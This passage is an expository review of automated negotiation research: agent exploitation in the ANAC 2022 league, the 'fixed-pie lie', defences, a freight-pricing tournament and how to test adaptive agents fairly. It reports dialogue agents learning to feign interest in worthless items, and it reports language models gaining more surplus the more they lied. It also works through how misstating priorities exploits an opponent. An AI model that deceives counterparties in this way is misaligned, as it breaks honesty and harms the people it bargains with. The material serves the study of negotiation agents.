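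Two agents from ANAC's 2022 league, which Renting analyses in his thesis, show how an adaptive agent can be exploited and how an attempt to exploit opponents can fail. DreamTeam109Agent becomes less demanding towards an opponent that has left it with low utility, and it accepts whatever is on offer when it expects no further round. It won the official competition, but in its sessions with ProcrastinAgent it averaged a utility of only 0.435, while ProcrastinAgent averaged 0.916. Tjaronchery10Agent tries to force concessions by refusing to make any in its first few sessions with an opponent, and softens if this has not worked after three sessions. It came 17th of 19 in a rerun of the league, with no deal in 32% of its sessions, because too few of its opponents gave in.

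### Misstating priorities

An opponent can also mislead an agent about its own preferences. *The Misrepresentation Game*, by Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, gives the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5, while the woman values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If both are honest, an equal deal gives her two apples and him the rest, worth $20 to each. But if she claims to like all fruit equally, three pieces each looks fair. She takes the apples, worth $30 to her, and he gets the oranges, worth $15 to him, and believes she did no better.

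In what Gratch and colleagues call the fixed-pie lie, a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the opponent, so that their interests seem completely opposed. People often expect opposed interests anyway, so the lie is easy to believe. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that both sides want a fair and efficient deal, it is the best possible lie. In a user study, people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch later found support for this model of lying in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations.

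The lie also works in the negotiation over price and delivery if the price can take any value from 100 to 120. Honest agents that wanted equal utilities would settle on about 101.80 with delivery in three weeks, worth 0.64 to each. If the seller claims the buyer's weights, 0.7 for price and 0.3 for delivery, any deal worth 0.5 to the buyer looks fair. The seller can then ask for about 105.70 with three weeks, which is actually worth 0.71 to it. With only three possible prices, however, lying leaves the seller worse off. The deal that looks fairest is 110 with two weeks, worth 0.5 to the seller, whereas the honest deal of 100 with three weeks would have been worth 0.6.

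Lying is riskier when agents exchange only offers. The seller could offer (120, 3), (120, 2) and (120, 1), and the simple frequency model would estimate the seller's weights at 0.58 for price and 0.42 for delivery. But the last offer is worth only 0.4 to the seller, and the buyer might accept it.

Agents can learn such tricks without instruction. The dialogue agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them and later give it up as a supposed compromise. *PieArena* (2026) found that language models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the surplus, with an increase of 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rates. This is a correlation, so it may only reflect that stronger negotiators lie more.

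### Defences

A minimum utility like ChargingBoul's protects an agent only from very bad deals. A minimum of 0.3 would not help the buyer in the opening example, who still gets 0.5 when exploited.

The buyer could instead make its concessions unpredictable. If it concedes to an apparent hardliner with probability p, a seller that holds out to the end earns 0.9p on average, compared with 0.5 for conceding openly. Pretending to be a hardliner therefore earns less than conceding openly when p is below 0.56, so the buyer has to hold firm in at least 44% of these sessions. It then loses an average of 0.22 in missed deals for each real hardliner it meets. This deters only sellers that can't concede at the last moment, because a seller that can do so risks nothing by bluffing.

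For this reason, SuperAgent, from the 2022 league, randomises its friendly behaviour at the end of a session. ProcrastinAgent averaged 0.688 against SuperAgent, much less than against DreamTeam109Agent, though SuperAgent and DreamTeam109Agent differ in other ways too.

Punishment is another deterrent when the same agents meet repeatedly. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues) looks for behaviour that punishes an exploiter enough while reducing the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. In the example, the buyer loses 0.5 per session by refusing a hardline seller's terms. Refusing is worthwhile only if the seller learns from it and the two meet often enough afterwards.

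An agent can also limit how far it trusts its opponent model. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) studies the trade-off between exploiting a predicted type of opponent and staying safe if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the buyer holds firm with probability λ when its model predicts a conceder, and otherwise concedes. It earns 0.6 + 0.3λ if the model is right and 0.5 − 0.5λ if the opponent is really a hardliner. With full trust (λ = 1) it therefore earns 0.9 or 0, and with half trust (λ = 0.5) it earns 0.75 or 0.25. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly require a learning agent to do nearly as well as the best response against a specified class of opponents, and to meet a separate payoff requirement against all others.

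An agent cannot tell from any of these measures whether adapting still helps. Renting and colleagues write that the 2022 portfolio agent has "no safeguards" to detect exploitation or a portfolio that no longer performs well. The agent could alternate between its selector and its best fixed strategy, and drop the selector if it did not achieve higher utility, but noise would make this comparison slow. If utility has a standard deviation of 0.3 between sessions, the agent would need almost 300 sessions with each to distinguish a gain of 0.05 from zero, and an opponent could change its behaviour in the meantime.

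### A tournament with protection against being read

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) includes two agents that seem to offer a test of opponent modelling and randomised offers. Its nine designs bargained over freight prices, each acting as both a shipper, which pays for transport, and a carrier, which provides it. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers based on the agreed prices, so an agent could reach a deal and still lose it to a rival.

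The balanced market had 400 negotiations. In two further conditions, one side had only seven agents, and the researchers rotated the missing pair through all 36 combinations, for 432 negotiations per condition. A carrier's margin is its price minus the route's reference price, and an unmatched agent scores 0. The averages, in dollars, were as follows:

| Design | Carrier margin, balanced | Carrier margin, carriers scarce | Carrier margin, shippers scarce | Shipper profit, balanced |
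|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with learned acceptance | 98.5 | 111.9 | 65.1 | 1,039 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals | 90.4 | 142.0 | 40.8 | 1,125 |
| Optimiser with trend model | 83.5 | 113.8 | 64.4 | 1,056 |
| Optimiser | 79.8 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 1,083 |
| Search | 71.4 | 115.2 | 30.6 | 1,069 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 61.4 | 59.9 | 1,064 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals | 28.7 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 788 |
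| Rules with estimated value of waiting | −21.8 | 0.2 | −40.4 | 1,067 |
| Rules | −45.8 | −18.5 | −62.1 | 1,094 |

No design was best in every setting, and the top four carriers in the balanced market were statistically tied. The policy trained without rivals was the best carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it found a match in only 16% of negotiations, because it had never learned that a rival could take its deal. The simplest rules were worst for carriers and second best for shippers, but among shippers in the balanced market, the only statistically significant differences were those in which the policy trained with rivals did worse.

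In a smaller market, nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters competed against three of these designs. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the trend-model optimiser and the stronger imitation agent, and won none. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

The plain optimiser adds a fixed allowance to the opponent's latest offer and treats the result as the price the opponent is equally likely to accept or refuse. It then chooses the offer with the highest expected value and shifts it slightly so that opponents can't easily recognise the formula. The other optimiser fits a straight line to all the opponent's offers and extends it by one step. It also draws its offer at random from a range where the expected value is within 5% of the best.

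As a carrier, the second optimiser earned $35 more per negotiation when carriers were scarce, $4 more in the balanced market and $11 less when shippers were scarce. On the shipper side, the differences ranged from −$27 to +$18, and none was significant.

These results can't show how much opponent modelling helps, because the plain optimiser already has a simple opponent model and the second optimiser changes both the model and the randomisation. The wider random range also extends only towards the opponent, so the second optimiser tends to concede a little more. Testing four versions, with each change present or absent, would separate their effects. Even then, the tournament could not test protection against an opponent that studies many negotiations, because none of the agents learned from one negotiation to the next.

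### Why tournament rankings shift

Average utility also depends on which agents take part. Renting recalculated the rankings of the 2022 league for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of its 19 agents. Every agent came first in some groups. ChargingBoul, which led the full rerun, won about a third of all groups, and SmartAgent, which came last, won 583.

Three of the agents also outscore one another in a cycle. Each pair met in 2,500 sessions:

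| Pair | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4410 and ThirdAgent | 0.798 | 0.708 |
| ThirdAgent and AgentFish | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| AgentFish and Agent4410 | 0.796 | 0.777 |

No single ranking of the three agents fits all these results. If they were the only entrants, Agent4410 would average 0.788, AgentFish 0.746 and ThirdAgent 0.720. In the full league, however, ThirdAgent ranked above Agent4410, and Agent4410 ranked above AgentFish.

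MiCRO, which does no opponent modelling, outscored its opponent in all 18 pairings, though one margin was within the noise. It came only tenth because 29% of its sessions ended without a deal. No agent earned more against MiCRO than a copy of MiCRO did, so if two players each chose MiCRO from the 19 agents, neither would gain by switching. Renting points out that ranking agents by their average score treats all opponents as equally likely, although people would probably stop using the weak ones. He considered several other ranking methods and found none convincing. Elo ratings, for instance, assume that there are no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

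In his conclusion, Renting argues that adding a strong agent to a benchmark changes the benchmark without necessarily improving it. A new agent that beats the old ones may only be specialised for the new set of agents.

### What a fair test needs

To measure the value of adaptation, researchers should compare an agent with versions of itself against the same opponents. The baseline should be the best fixed strategy available to the agent, because otherwise the benefit of a good bidding curve can be mistaken for the benefit of adaptation. An oracle selector shows the largest possible gain over that baseline. A gain of 0.03 is impressive if the oracle gains 0.04, but modest if it gains 0.10. Both the opponents and the problems must be new to the agent, or it may be using what it memorised in training. Renting and colleagues met nearly all these conditions in 2022, but they didn't test the selector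 without its information about the opponent. Researchers could run that test with the existing selector by giving it the record of a different opponent.

Renting ran a related experiment with the 2022 league by deleting all the agents' memories after every session. DreamTeam109Agent rose from 17th without memory to third with it, while SmartAgent fell from eighth to 19th. But because every agent lost its memory at once, each change in rank also reflects changes in the other agents' performance. An agent built to rely on its memory may also do worse without it than a good fixed strategy would, which would exaggerate the benefit of learning.

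The length of the test also affects the results. The competition had 50 rounds, but in a rerun with 1,000, scores shifted noticeably until about round 400, and AgentFO2 got worse as it gathered more experience. A thorough test would therefore run long enough for opponents to learn as well, and include at least one opponent trained to exploit the adaptive agent.

### Gains for both sides and gains for one

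Adaptation raises the joint gain when it prevents a failed session, as when the buyer concedes to a real hardliner. Better trades can also help both sides, but the seller's bluff only moves utility from one side to the other. In a negotiation over price alone, such as the freight tournament, a better price for one side is always a loss for the other, so adaptation can raise the joint gain only by securing deals that would otherwise fail or by matching trading partners better.

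Competitive agents often fail to reach a deal. In the rerun of the 2022 league, 18.4% of sessions ended without one. Renting grouped the negotiation problems by the distance between the most even efficient outcome and the point where both sides get a utility of 1. Agents reached a deal in 93% of sessions where this distance was below 0.2, and in 68% where it was above 0.325. The distance is 0.5 for the buyer and seller with three prices and three delivery times.

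| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.696 | 89.1% |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 0.740 | 94.5% |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 0.595 | 81.2% |
| Agent007 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 99.0% |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 0.911 | 99.7% |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 0.362 | 57.4% |

DreamTeam109Agent reached more deals than the other leading agents, so its ability to learn seems to have helped its opponents too. SmartAgent also learned, but both it and its opponents gained little.

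People may be even less willing than programs to give in. In *Deal or No Deal?*, agents trained to bargain for points held out longer against people than did agents trained only to imitate human dialogue. People walked away from the point-trained agents more often, even though they earned nothing by doing so. Training with a simulated partner had not prepared the agents for this.

An agent can avoid most failed negotiations by conceding. AgentFish almost always reached a deal this way, but its opponents took most of the gain. Renting identifies no clear solution to this problem. Agents designed for the joint benefit are easy to exploit, and the social pressure that restrains some human negotiators doesn't affect programs.
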